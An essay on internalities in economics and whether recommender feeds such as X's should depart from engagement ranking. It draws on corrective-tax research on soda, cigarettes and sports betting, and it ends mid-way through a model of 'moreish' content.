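# Internalities and the case for recommender systems that depart from revealed engagement

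## Engagement, revealed preference and internalities

An internality is a harm or benefit to oneself that one fails to take into account when choosing. Smoking and overeating are the usual examples, and economists use estimates of such harms to work out how high a tax on sugary drinks should be. The idea also applies to recommender systems, the software that selects and orders items such as posts or videos for each user of a platform. Most large platforms order these items mainly by the user's predicted behaviour, such as clicking, commenting or continuing to watch. If people harm their later selves by using these services, and don't consider that harm when deciding to use them, then a ranking based on their behaviour won't account for it either. There may then be a case for showing them something other than what they are most likely to click on or watch. Whether that case holds, and how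 large a change it would justify, depends partly on measurement and partly on ethics.

### How a platform ranks a feed

"Engagement" is the industry's word for what a user does with an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting or watching. Retention is whether users keep coming back, which companies track with counts such as daily active users. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) draw this distinction in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms.

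X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest platform to describe because it has published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced the 2025 version from the screen back to the components that feed it. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts from accounts the user does and does not follow. Machine-learning models then predict how the user would engage with each one. Filters before and after the ranking remove posts that are too old, that the user has already seen or that other systems flag as unsafe. Finally, the system adds advertisements.

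The ranking stage turns many predictions into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write X's score as a weighted sum:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the predicted probability that the user will take a certain action on the post, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. In the code X released in 2023, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5.

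Suppose a friend's holiday photograph has a predicted probability of 0.20 for a like, 0.02 for a repost and 0.01 for a reply. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 13.5, its score on these three terms is 0.10 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.255. A provocative political remark with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.025 scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.3375, or about 0.358, so it ranks above the photograph. In the weights that X published in August 2026, the reply weight was down to 5.0. With that change alone, the photograph scores 0.170 and the remark 0.145, so the order flips even though the user and the predictions are the same. Li and Gao describe predicting reactions as a forecasting task and setting the weights as a judgment made by the platform.

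The weights also allow for how common each action is, however, so they do not directly measure what users value. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, explains that a rare action needs a large weight for its small probability to affect the score. This helps explain why a predicted report to the moderators carried a weight of −234, while each predicted second of viewing added only 0.004. The weights also change over time. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Peter Mick, an X user who reads each release, lists the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" as 43.2 in August 2026 and 55.72 by December.

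Other platforms use the same basic form. Cunningham and colleagues describe the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a linear combination of engagement predictions, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021) gives the example of Juan, who is more likely to like a friend's running video but more likely to comment on an article about the Milky Way. The company therefore needs some way to combine the two predictions.

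Few companies rank by engagement alone. Meta, which owns Facebook, also asks samples of users whether a post was "worth your time", trains models to predict the answers, and adds those predictions to the ranking score. Five of the seven platforms at the 2024 workshop used surveys about single items in a similar way. "Ranking by engagement" is therefore shorthand for ranking by a score that depends mostly on predicted engagement.

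### What the score assumes

The score is a weighted forecast of behaviour. Treating it as a measure of what the user wants, or of how much a post will benefit them, requires the assumption that people's choices show what is best for them by their own standards. Economists call this revealed preference. The idea goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to base the theory of consumer demand on observed purchases instead of unobservable feelings of satisfaction.

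*It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech*, by the economists Sgarro and Ramachandran (2025), explains how the assumption enters on YouTube. The time a user spends watching is taken to be the time she wants to spend watching, which is in turn taken to be what is best for her. Either inference can fail. The first fails when an action does not express a want, as when someone replies to a post because it made them furious. The second fails when a person wants something in the moment but is worse off for having it by her own standards, and this is where internalities arise.

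Companies sometimes write as if engagement obviously reveals preference. After explaining how it predicts likes, Facebook adds that liking "is not the only way people express their preferences" and then mentions sharing, watching and commenting. But a company can rank by engagement without believing that it reveals preference. *Better Feeds*, by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute, gives a simpler motive, which is that clicks and views this quarter benefit a business that sells advertising, and that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. A company needs the revealed-preference assumption to claim that the resulting feed also serves the user.

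Treating engagement as revealed preference has several advantages as a default. People know things about their own tastes that no engineer or official knows, their behaviour is easy to observe, and nobody has to judge other people's pleasures. So anyone who favours a departure from engagement, meaning a ranking that knowingly gives up some predicted engagement to serve users better, has to say exactly where behaviour fails to reflect the user's good. Pointing out that people click on rubbish is not enough, because some people like rubbish.

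### The internality

The term "internality" comes from *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein, Prelec and Vaughan, 1993). It refers to a "within-person externality", a consequence of a person's own behaviour that affects them but that they underweigh or ignore.

Herrnstein and colleagues give the example of a diner who lives on hamburger and caviar, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often one eats it, but caviar becomes less enjoyable with repetition. A diner who took this into account would ration the caviar so that each helping remained better than a hamburger. A diner who picks whatever tastes better right now will eat caviar until it is no better than hamburger. Herrnstein and colleagues call this second pattern melioration.

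The difference between the two diners comes down to one term. Let U₁ be today's satisfaction and U₂ tomorrow's, and let C and H be today's helpings of caviar and hamburger. If the two foods cost the same, the diner stops adding caviar at the point where

∂U₁/∂C + μ · ∂U₂/∂C = ∂U₁/∂H

The left side is the satisfaction from one more helping of caviar today, plus its effect on tomorrow, which is negative here. The factor μ is the share of that later effect that the diner counts. A diner with μ = 1 counts all of it and does as well as possible, while a diner with μ = 0 counts none of it and so meliorates. The diner leaves (1 − μ) · ∂U₂/∂C uncounted. The marginal internality is the uncounted harm from one more unit, measured in money. For a feed, the natural unit is an hour of use.

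In this formula, the size of an internality depends on how much of the later effect the person ignores, not on the effect's total size. A severe harm that someone fully takes into account adds nothing to it. The internality has the opposite sign when the person underrates a benefit. For example, someone who underestimates how much better a run will make them feel tomorrow runs too little.

People miss such effects even when they are simple. In an earlier experiment that the 1993 paper reviews, 17 people earned two cents for each press of one of two keys during a ten-minute session. The wait before the next turn was always two seconds shorter after the first key than after the second, but both waits grew with the share of first-key presses among the last ten choices. The best policy was to press the second key every time, which nobody did. All but one of the subjects pressed the first key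 more often, and more than 40 per cent pressed it at least nine times in ten. Pressing only the first key would have earned about two-thirds of the maximum. Impatience is not a very good explanation, because the subjects could not spend the money until the session was over. It seems more likely that they failed to see how their choices affected later waits or did not know how to act on it. In the 1993 experiments, explicit instructions on how to maximise earnings helped only partly, and people did worse when the effect of a choice was spread over a longer run of later choices.

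That last finding is the most suggestive for feeds. Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, had already argued that choices distributed over time, including how people spend their leisure, can go predictably wrong by the person's own preferences. Someone scrolling through short videos makes such a choice every few seconds, and no single choice does visible damage. Still, the results with keys and coins show only that people can overlook an internality, not that social media users do.

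### Why people leave costs out

Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Should We Tax Sugar-Sweetened Beverages?*, argue that people ignore effects on themselves because they are misinformed or because they focus on the present and do not fully consider future consequences. A third reason is inattention to habit, which the work on melioration highlights.

Economists usually model the focus on the present, or present bias, with two discount factors. A person at time t values a stream of satisfactions u as

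Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary patience. It discounts each further period by the same proportion and causes no inconsistency. The factor β, when it is below 1, adds a further discount to everything in the future. It measures the strength of present bias, the tendency to give immediate rewards more weight than one wanted to give them when planning ahead.

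A viewer could watch one more hour of video at eleven at night. The hour would bring 6 units of pleasure immediately and 8 units of tiredness the next day. We assume that β is 0.6 and, because the period is so short, that δ is 1. At noon, both the pleasure and the tiredness lie ahead, so she values the extra hour at 0.6 × (6 − 8) = −1.2 and plans to go to bed. By eleven, nothing but the time has changed. The pleasure is now immediate, so β discounts only the tiredness. She values the hour at 6 − 0.6 × 8 = 1.2 and watches.

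The uncounted cost is 8 − 4.8 = 3.2 units. Not every late hour is a mistake, because present bias changes what she does only when the pleasure of the video is worth between 4.8 and 8 units. If it were worth 9, she would watch at eleven and would have approved of it at noon, and if it were worth 4, she would go to bed with or without present bias. Treating the 3.2 units as an error also assumes that her judgement at noon should override her judgement at eleven. That assumption requires a welfare criterion, a rule that says which of a person's conflicting judgements counts as her good, and the formula does not supply one.

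The psychiatrist George Ainslie cites scores of experiments showing such reversals, in which people switch from a larger, later reward to a smaller, sooner one as both draw near. People regularly reversed their choices over weeks or months when the reward was money, and within a single laboratory session when it was comfort, such as relief from a loud noise. They did not do so for small sums of money paid out within a session. A video is more like the comfort than the money because its reward is immediate. Loewenstein adds that, apart from any dislike of waiting, cravings, moods and emotions can lead people to act against what they themselves see as their interest. This may matter more for an infuriating post than for a dull one.

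Wrong beliefs differ from present bias in that information can correct them. Suppose the same viewer has no present bias but expects the extra hour to cause 3 units of tiredness when it will cause 8. She compares 6 with 3 and watches. If she learns the true figure and believes it, she stops, whereas the present-biased viewer watches even though she already knows the figure. Viewers may also be wrong about what is in the video. Sgarro and Ramachandran mention people who come to believe false medical claims online and damage their health, a harm they could hardly have taken into account when they pressed play.

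With habits, people overlook how their present choices change what they will want or be able to enjoy later. The example in the 1993 paper is a workaholic whose long hours spoil life at home. As evenings with the family become less pleasant, work becomes relatively more attractive, so the person spends more time on the habit as its harm grows. The same could happen with time spent on a phone.

A personalised feed also creates a feedback loop. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* lists, among the inputs to its predictions, how often a user watched a video for more than 30 seconds in the past 14 days. Watching tonight therefore affects what the system offers next week. A viewer who doesn't consider this effect overlooks another consequence for herself, though how much this matters in practice is an open question.

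### What is not an internality

A harm that people do to themselves is an internality only to the extent that they failed to allow for it when they chose. Allcott and colleagues stress that a consumer of sugary drinks may rationally accept the health risk because the enjoyment outweighs it. Similarly, a student who stays up to watch a football final, knowing how she will feel in the morning, has already taken that into account. Even solid evidence that social media harms its users therefore doesn't measure an internality unless we also know how much of the harm they had already allowed for.

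An externality is a harm or benefit to other people that the chooser does not take into account. One act can produce both an externality and an internality. A man who spends an evening abusing strangers in the comments hurts them, and may also lose sleep he would rather have had. The two effects should be considered separately because the reasons for intervening differ. Restricting what he can post to protect the strangers is ordinary protection of third parties, but steering or restricting his choices for his own good is paternalism.

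Regret is a symptom of an internality, but not a very reliable one. Someone who takes a sensible gamble and loses may regret it without having overlooked anything. A diner who has ruined caviar for himself by eating too much of it may feel no regret if he never notices that his own eating was the cause. Surveys in which users say they regret their time online are therefore evidence of an internality, but the regret they report is not a measure of the harm they failed to take into account.

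A habit is not necessarily a sign of error. In their 1988 theory of rational addiction, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy showed that a person could foresee how today's consumption will increase tomorrow's craving, take this fully into account, and consume anyway. Few people think this describes most smokers, but it does show that repetition and craving do not prove that someone has ignored a later harm. Herrnstein and colleagues themselves point out that people often consider how consumption now will affect them later, as when they fast before a good dinner or avoid drugs for fear of addiction.

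A platform's market power is the easiest of these to confuse with an internality, because it too leaves users worse off than they might be. If all of someone's friends are on one service, its owner can add advertisements or let quality slip, and the user will stay. She may have correctly judged that leaving would be worse. She lacks a good alternative, and the remedy is competition, for instance through rules that let her take her contacts to another service. Competition would do much less to correct an internality, because platforms competing for a user's attention at eleven at night have no obvious reason to favor what she planned at noon.

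### Hard cases

Suppose someone sets aside a rainy Saturday for six hours of videos, enjoys them, skips the gym and would do it again. On the whole this is not a mistake, and a ranking that broke up the day would make her worse off. But if her enjoyment has faded so much by the last hour that only present bias keeps her watching, that hour is bad for her even though the binge as a whole is good. Internalities depend on each additional unit of use, so a verdict on "social media use" in general is of limited help.

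Suppose someone watches a language lesson every morning and is glad of the habit. If he fully accounts for the later benefits when he chooses to watch, there is no internality to correct. If he underrates them, the internality is positive, and a ranking that served him better would show him more lessons than one based on his clicks. Departing from engagement therefore doesn't always mean reducing use.

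Upsetting posts are harder to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study that surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds against the answers. Posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to be amplified into the "For You" feed than posts in line with them. The senior author, Michael Bernstein, explains that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry, and that platforms treat both as a wish for more. This is good evidence against inferring preference from engagement, the first step in the revealed-preference argument, but weaker evidence of an internality. A reader may be upset by a report that a medicine in her cupboard is contaminated, but she would be right to want it near the top of her feed. A post written to provoke her, which she answers and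 then broods over for an hour, may harm her in ways she did not consider. Both posts can clash with her values and draw a reply. They differ in whether she would still choose to see them if she took all the later effects into account, which a values score cannot show.

In the last example, a viewer laughs at a clip that mocks a stranger, then forgets it and loses nothing, but the stranger is humiliated in front of a million people. The clip creates an externality, possibly a grave one, but no internality. A platform may have excellent reasons to demote it, but the viewer's own good isn't one of them.

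### The argument in premises

With these distinctions in place, the case for a ranking that departs from engagement needs five premises.

1. **The use of recommender systems contains an internality.** Users bring costs on themselves that they do not fully count, over and above the harms they knowingly accept and the harms that fall on others.
2. **Someone can measure it.** The estimate must be good enough to indicate how far to change a ranking, and preferably for which users and which items. Without it, the first premise gives a direction and no distance.
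3. **Some standard of the user's good is defensible.** When the planner at noon and the viewer at eleven disagree, there must be a reason to side with one of them that does not reduce to someone else's taste in videos.
4. **A changed ranking can reduce the internality at acceptable cost.** The costs include pleasures lost by users who had made no mistake, and the chance that people simply take their late hour to another app.
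5. **Someone may legitimately make the change.** That could be the platform, a regulator, or the users themselves with better tools.

If all five premises hold, a recommender system should give up some predicted engagement for its users' sake, and the second and fourth determine how much.

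## How economists turn an internality into a corrective tax

In 1920 Arthur Pigou argued for taxing goods whose use harms other people. Buyers who ignore the harm buy too much, and a corrective tax adds the value of the harm to the price, so they choose as if they had considered it. Economists now apply the same reasoning to internalities. To set such a tax, they need to know the monetary value of the harm that people ignore and how strongly people respond to a higher price.

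### Two demand curves for one person

One woman's demand curve for a soft drink plots the price on the vertical axis and the ounces she buys each week on the horizontal axis. It slopes down because she buys more when the drink is cheaper. The height of the curve at any quantity is what one more ounce seems worth to her when she buys it.

A second curve, below the first, shows the same woman's demand without the bias. She would know what sugar does to her and give next year's health the weight she gives it when planning ahead, so she would want less at every price. The vertical distance between the curves is the marginal internality, b, here in cents per ounce. Allcott and colleagues build their overview of soda taxes on this diagram, and they stress that b has to be in money. Much of behavioural economics only establishes that a bias exists, which is not enough to set a tax.

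Without a tax, the woman buys until the next ounce seems worth exactly its price. She overrates every ounce by b, so the last one is really worth b less than she pays for it. Suppose the government adds a tax of t cents per ounce and the shop passes all of it on. She cuts her purchases by some amount Δq. Each ounce she gives up had seemed worth between 0 and t cents more than its old price, or t/2 on average, and she loses that. She also escapes b cents of harm on each. The tax on the ounces she still buys moves money from her to the government, which can hand it back, so it cancels out. The net gain is

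Δq · b − Δq · t/2

If demand is a straight line, Δq equals s · t, where the slope s is the number of ounces by which purchases fall for each cent of tax. Substituting gives

gain = s(bt − t²/2)

Each small increase in the tax changes the gain at the rate s(b − t). The gain therefore grows until t = b, where it reaches sb²/2, then falls to zero at t = 2b. Any higher tax leaves her worse off than no tax.

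For example, let b be 1 cent and s be 10 ounces. The best tax is then 1 cent, which makes her 5 cents a week better off. A tax of 0.5 or 1.5 cents makes her 3.75 cents better off, so a tax that is off by half in either direction still delivers three-quarters of the benefit, which is reassuring because nobody knows b exactly. But a tax of 3 cents costs her 15 cents a week, three times what she gains from the best tax.

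Because a single tax applies to people who differ, b should be an average weighted by how much each person cuts back in response to the tax. For example, suppose a compulsive buyer overlooks 5 cents of harm per ounce but buys the same amount at any price, while an unbiased buyer responds strongly to price. A tax changes only the second buyer's purchases, so the average marginal internality and the corrective tax are both zero, no matter how much the first buyer harms himself. The weighting can also raise the tax. *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (2009) shows that, under assumptions about self-control that it treats as reasonable, the best tax is higher than the simple average of people's distortions.

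### Cigarettes and potato chips

Under Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, only the harm smokers do to others can justify a tax. Gruber explains that this harm is fairly small by most measures. Smokers add to public medical costs, but many die before collecting the Social Security pensions they have paid for. By that reasoning, the best American cigarette tax might have been below its 1995 level.

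In 2001 Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept most of this theory and added present bias. Their smokers still look ahead, so both versions fit the evidence that real smokers do too, such as cutting down when they know a price rise is coming. But the policy conclusions differ widely. Gruber and Kőszegi estimated that present bias raises the best tax by at least a dollar a pack. In a later essay for NIHCM, a health-policy foundation, Gruber drew on their joint work to put the necessary tax at $5 to $10 a pack. He also noted that eight in ten smokers want to quit and more than half of serious attempts fail within a week.

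These figures can be so large because smoking does so much harm. If a pack costs a smoker $30 in lost health and she ignores a fifth of that when deciding to smoke, the internality is $6. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how one values lost years of life and on the degree of present bias.

A tax also falls on people who make no mistake. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2005), in *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, use the example of a bag of potato chips to explain why the tax can still be justified. Suppose the bag costs 1 and does later health damage worth 2. A person should buy it only if the pleasure is worth more than 3. Someone with a β of 0.9 discounts both the damage and the money, which she would otherwise spend later, by 10%, so she buys whenever the pleasure exceeds 2.7.

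A tax of 0.10 changes the behaviour of only those unbiased people whose pleasure lies between 3 and 3.10, and they lose at most 0.10 each. It also stops present-biased people whose pleasure lies between 2.70 and 2.79 from buying, and each of them gains between 0.21 and 0.30. A small tax therefore prevents the worst purchases by biased people while deterring only the least valuable purchases by everyone else. If some people are present-biased and everyone's welfare counts equally, the best tax in this model is above zero.

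The tax can also be sizeable. O'Donoghue and Rabin calculate that, with the same health cost and half the population at a β of 0.9, the best tax is 14.9 per cent of the price. It falls to 5.6 per cent if only a fifth of people are biased. Both figures assume a level of present bias for illustration rather than estimating it.

In *Optimal sin taxes* (2006), O'Donoghue and Rabin put the argument into the standard framework for optimal taxation and again assume that the government returns the proceeds. With equal refunds, people with good self-control tend to gain, because they eat fewer chips and so pay less tax than they get back. People with poor self-control may gain too if the tax changes their eating enough, but if it barely changes what they eat, they mostly pay more.

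O'Donoghue and Rabin also suggest a "sin licence". The government sets a high tax but sells a cheap exemption in advance, so that people decide about next month's chips before they are tempted. In the simplest case, where everyone knows their future tastes, a one-cent licence leads nearly everyone to the right choice. The licence is less useful against wrong beliefs, because someone who underestimates the health damage will underestimate it just as much when planning ahead.

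### Who pays and who benefits

American households with incomes below $10,000 buy about 101 litres of sugary drinks per adult each year, and households above $100,000 buy about half that. A soda tax is therefore regressive in its payments, meaning that it weighs most on the poor. Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky (2019), in *Regressive Sin Taxes, with an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax*, derived a formula that allows for this. In the notation used here, it is approximately

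t = b(1 + σ) + e − Cov(g, q)/s

- b is the average marginal internality, weighted by how much each person cuts back.
- e is the externality per ounce, mainly health costs that other people share through insurance.
- g is the value society places on an extra dollar for a household at a given income, compared with a dollar of public money. A weight of 1.5 makes a dollar for that household worth $1.50 to the treasury.
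- σ (sigma) measures how far the benefits of correction go to households with a high g. It is positive when poorer people have larger internalities or cut back more.
- q is the part of the difference in consumption between income groups that comes from different tastes and not from the difference in income itself.
- Cov(g, q) is the covariance of the two, which is positive when the households with the highest weights also have the strongest taste for the good.
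- s is again the slope of demand, now averaged over the population.

If a dollar is worth the same in everyone's hands, σ and the covariance are both zero, and the tax is b + e. Otherwise the last term lowers the tax on goods that the poor particularly like. That term matters less when people respond strongly to price, because the tax then changes more behaviour per dollar collected. If hardly anyone responds, the tax mostly just takes money from the poor, and the best policy may be a subsidy.

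The distinction between tastes and income comes from the theory of the income tax. If the poor drank more soda only because they were poor, the government could compensate them fully through lower income taxes or higher benefits. Compensating them this way costs more if they drink more because their tastes differ. When the income tax is fixed, as it is for a city, Allcott and colleagues replace q with actual consumption and add a small correction for the effect on how much people work.

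Only the internality is multiplied by 1 + σ. When someone drinks less soda, the health insurance savings are spread over everybody, but the drinker gets the internality benefit. Correction can therefore be progressive even when the tax payments are regressive.

Suppose a poorer household buys 60 ounces a week and a richer one buys 30, and a tax of 1 cent per ounce makes each cut back by 30 per cent. The poorer household then pays 42 cents in tax and the richer one 21. The poorer household overlooks 1.1 cents of harm per ounce and the richer one 0.8, so by the gain formula the correction is worth 18 × (1.1 − 0.5) = 10.8 cents to the poorer household and 9 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 2.7 cents to the richer. The poorer household pays twice as much tax and gains four times as much from the correction, but it is still worse off until the revenue is returned. With equal refunds of 31.5 cents, it gains only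 0.3 cents overall, against 13.2 cents for the richer household. Whether poorer households benefit from a corrective tax therefore depends heavily on how the revenue is used.

### The soda estimate

To measure b, Allcott and colleagues estimated how much soda people would buy if they were well informed and had perfect self-control. They call such a person the "counterfactual normative consumer". Their data came from a panel of about 60,000 American households that scan the barcodes of their groceries for the market-research company Nielsen.

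First they measured how purchases responded to price, using price changes that retail chains made across many stores at once and not in reaction to local demand. A price rise of 1 per cent reduced purchases by about 1.4 per cent. They then surveyed 20,640 adults from the panel in October 2017. Respondents answered 28 questions about nutrition and reported how far they agreed that they drank sugary drinks "more often than I should". They also rated how much they liked various drinks, leaving health aside, and how much they cared about staying healthy.

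Allcott and colleagues next estimated how purchases varied with nutrition knowledge and self-control among people with similar tastes, incomes, education and other characteristics. Their benchmark combined the average knowledge score of the 24 dietitians and nutritionists in the sample with the answer "not at all" to the self-control question. The specialists' average score was 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for all respondents. The researchers predicted that the average household would buy 31 per cent less if it met this benchmark. The figure was 37 per cent when they used respondents' own reports of what they drank, which include drinks away from home.

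The last step converts ounces into cents by finding the price cut that would raise purchases as much as the bias does. If a bias adds 15 per cent to consumption and each 1 per cent price cut adds 1.5 per cent, the bias is equivalent to a price cut of 10 per cent. For soda, this method gave an average marginal internality of 0.91 cents an ounce (about a quarter of the price) from the purchase data and 2.14 cents from the self-reports.

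For the externality, Allcott and colleagues used an outside estimate that each ounce adds about 1 cent to health costs, of which insurance covers about 85 per cent. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income. Their main calculation holds the income tax at its current level and breaks down as follows.

| Part of the tax | Cents per ounce |
|---|---|
| Externality | 0.85 |
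| Average marginal internality | 0.93 |
| Extra weight because poorer households gain most from correction | 0.19 |
| Reduction because poorer households pay more of the tax | −0.55 |
| Best tax | 1.42 |

In the overview, they round the parts and get a tax of about 1.5 cents. Most of their alternative assumptions gave between 1 and 2.1 cents, while a tax that ignored internalities would be only about 0.4 cents. If the government could also set the income tax optimally, the best soda tax in the main calculation would drop to 0.41 cents, partly because a soda tax slightly discourages work and the resulting loss of income tax revenue would then be larger.

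The method's main weakness is that it treats a correlation as a cause. People who know less about nutrition buy more soda, but some may know less because they care less about their health, and teaching them would not change what they want. Allcott and colleagues included questions about taste and health to account for such differences, and they call the assumption that none remain the key weakness of their approach. Answers to the self-control question also partly reflect consumption itself, since someone who never drinks soda can hardly agree that she drinks it too often. The estimate could also be too low, because the survey covers only two biases and any others that raise consumption would make the true internality larger.

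An experiment that taught people about nutrition would avoid the first problem. Such trials have had limited effects on soda drinking, but Allcott and colleagues note that this is hard to interpret, because knowledge may matter little or the lessons may have been incomplete or soon forgotten. The figure of 31 to 37 per cent is best read as a careful estimate that relies on an assumption nobody has tested directly.

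### How an estimate limits policy

An estimate of b also shows where intervention should stop. The best tax does not minimise soda drinking, because people correctly weigh much of the enjoyment they get from it. The tax should be on sugar rather than volume, because sugar causes the harm. Allcott and colleagues calculate that a tax on sugar content would bring 43 per cent more health benefit than one on volume. By the same logic, a tax should cover diet drinks and fruit juice only if they also cause harm that people overlook, and it should be highest where internalities are largest. If they are largest among children, very high taxes or even a ban in schools may be justified.

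People can also avoid a tax by shopping elsewhere. When Berkeley, California, taxed sugary drinks, increased purchases just outside the city offset about half the reduction inside it. With that much leakage, the best tax for a single city could be as low as 0.53 cents.

A ban works like a tax so high that nobody buys. Let H be the most that any buyer would pay above the shop price for the first unit. With straight-line demand, a ban yields a net gain of s(bH − H²/2), which is positive only if b is larger than H/2. This means the uncounted harm per unit must exceed the average benefit, net of price, that buyers believe they get from a unit. That condition is much harder to meet than b being above zero.

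Many governments have subsidised efficient light bulbs or banned traditional ones, partly because they believed shoppers overlook electricity costs. *Sin Taxes* (Allcott, Lockwood and Taubinsky, 2023) summarises two experiments on this question that Allcott and Taubinsky published in 2015. The researchers gave clear information about running costs to a random group of shoppers and none to the rest. If inattention was holding back demand for efficient bulbs, the information should have raised it. The information raised demand enough to support a moderate subsidy, but not enough to justify banning traditional bulbs. Because of the random assignment, this evidence does not share the soda study's main weakness.

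Even a large bias may not justify banning a product. In related work on American state lotteries, measures of innumeracy, poor statistical reasoning and similar biases accounted for 43 per cent of ticket purchases. In the researchers' model, the large multistate games still raised welfare overall, though they may harm the heaviest spenders.

### A recent estimate from sports betting

*Do Sports Bettors Need Consumer Protection?* (Brown, Grasley and Guido, 2025) estimated internalities among 444 Americans who bet frequently on sports. Participants answered three surveys over two months in 2024 and linked their betting accounts to the study so the researchers could see their actual bets.

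The surveys asked participants how much they expected to win or lose for every $100 they wagered over the next 30 days. On average they expected to break even, but they lost $7.50 per $100. The expected loss is the real price of a bet, so the average bettor thought that price was zero.

To measure self-control, Brown and colleagues offered participants a "Bet Less Bonus" of $6 for every $10 by which they reduced their average daily betting, and found out what fixed payment each would accept instead. They calculated that people content with their future betting would have valued the bonus at $15.72 on average. Participants valued it at $17.58, which implies they would have paid $1.86 to make themselves bet less in future. Since they expected the bonus to cut their betting by $274, the self-control problem comes to about 0.7 cents per dollar bet. This is a small part of the total internality,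 and counting it as an error assumes that long-run preferences should take priority, which some economists dispute.

On a simple average, the two biases add up to about 8.5 cents per dollar, but the best uniform tax is 4.97 cents. The tax is lower because the people who bet the most are less overoptimistic, and they get more weight because a tax changes their betting by the most dollars. That is still more than twice the average American tax rate in 2023, which was 2.02 cents.

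Brown and colleagues compared each bettor's forecasts with that bettor's own results, so they did not need to assume that informed and uninformed people share the same tastes. They used hypothetical questions to measure how bettors respond to price, though using other measures of that response barely changed the best tax. Nearly all participants were men, most had degrees, and they scored as less biased than typical weekly bettors on standard questionnaires, so the internality may be larger among bettors in general.

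The estimates also varied widely between people. About 9 per cent of participants were too pessimistic about their returns, while 10 per cent were too optimistic by more than 20 cents on the dollar. A uniform tax discourages both groups, and in the model it yields a gain of $5.70 per bettor per week, about half the $11.50 from a tax fitted to each person. A ban would do worse, because the payment participants demanded to give up betting for 30 days was larger, on average, than the harm they had overlooked through overoptimism.

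Correcting the mistaken beliefs directly would in principle be better than taxing everyone, but it proved difficult. Showing bettors their past results did not make them less overoptimistic, because they expected to do better in future and had not been overrating their past results. Prompting them to set spending limits helped only partly, as many who wanted to bet less declined to set them. In a policy brief, Stanford IFDM (2026), a research initiative on financial decision-making, describes such tools as largely ineffective.

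A tax on particular kinds of bet looks more promising. Bettors who favoured parlays, which pay out only if several predictions all come true, were more overoptimistic than other bettors by 18 cents on the dollar. If parlays cause the overoptimism, the best tax rate on parlays is more than three times the rate on other bets, and setting separate rates recovers about half of the benefit that a uniform tax misses. If overoptimistic people just tend to like parlays, a higher rate on parlays is still worthwhile, but the extra benefit is smaller.

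## Why engagement can rise while users become worse off

A feed adapts to what its users watch, unlike a soft drink, which stays the same however much of it people buy. If users sometimes keep watching against their own wishes, the platform may supply more of whatever kept them watching.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of how engagement can rise while users become worse off. They start with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without meaning to. A host who infers that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the guest had eaten a bowl of salad instead, refilling it would probably have been right.

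Like the host, the platform in the model means well. It tries to make users as well off as possible but can observe only what they do, so it treats longer visits as a sign of happier users. Kleinberg and colleagues leave out the profit motive to show that good intentions alone would not remove the problem.

### A user with two selves

The user in the model has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. The model's welfare criterion counts only the reflective self's gains and losses. Four numbers describe her situation:

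- v is the average value of an item to her while she is still interested.
- W is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she is still interested. A high q means that the content has a long span of real interest.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item before the reflective self can consider leaving. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

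At the start of a visit she wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W more to her than her alternative. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which gives her nothing and costs her W. Adding the two phases gives her expected net gain, E[S], and the expected number of items she sees, E[T]:

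E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit. If the first formula gives a negative number, she stays away, and her gain and engagement are both zero.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| p | Items seen | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
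| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.909 | 20 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

The platform can measure only the middle column. Engagement doubles, then falls to zero when p passes 0.909 and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who announce they are deleting their accounts, who are often among the heaviest users.

At p = 0.9, the internality comes from the last nine items. Each leaves her 1 unit worse off, and her impulsive self ignores the whole loss. She took these losses into account when she decided to open the app, but nothing makes her do so when she decides whether to continue. The first ten items involve no ignored loss. Averaging the loss over all 19 items would give 0.47 units per item, which is too high for the first ten and too low for the last nine.

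Suppose one feed shows gossip clips with p = 0.9 and q = 0.9, so on average the user sees 19 items and gains 1. Another shows woodworking lessons with p = 0 and q = 0.947. She again sees about 19 items, but gains about 19 because she wanted all of them. Average session length therefore can't be used to distinguish the two feeds. The full distribution of session lengths would distinguish this pair, but it isn't enough in general, because swapping p and q leaves the probability of every session length unchanged and can still change the user's gain greatly.

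### The content manifold

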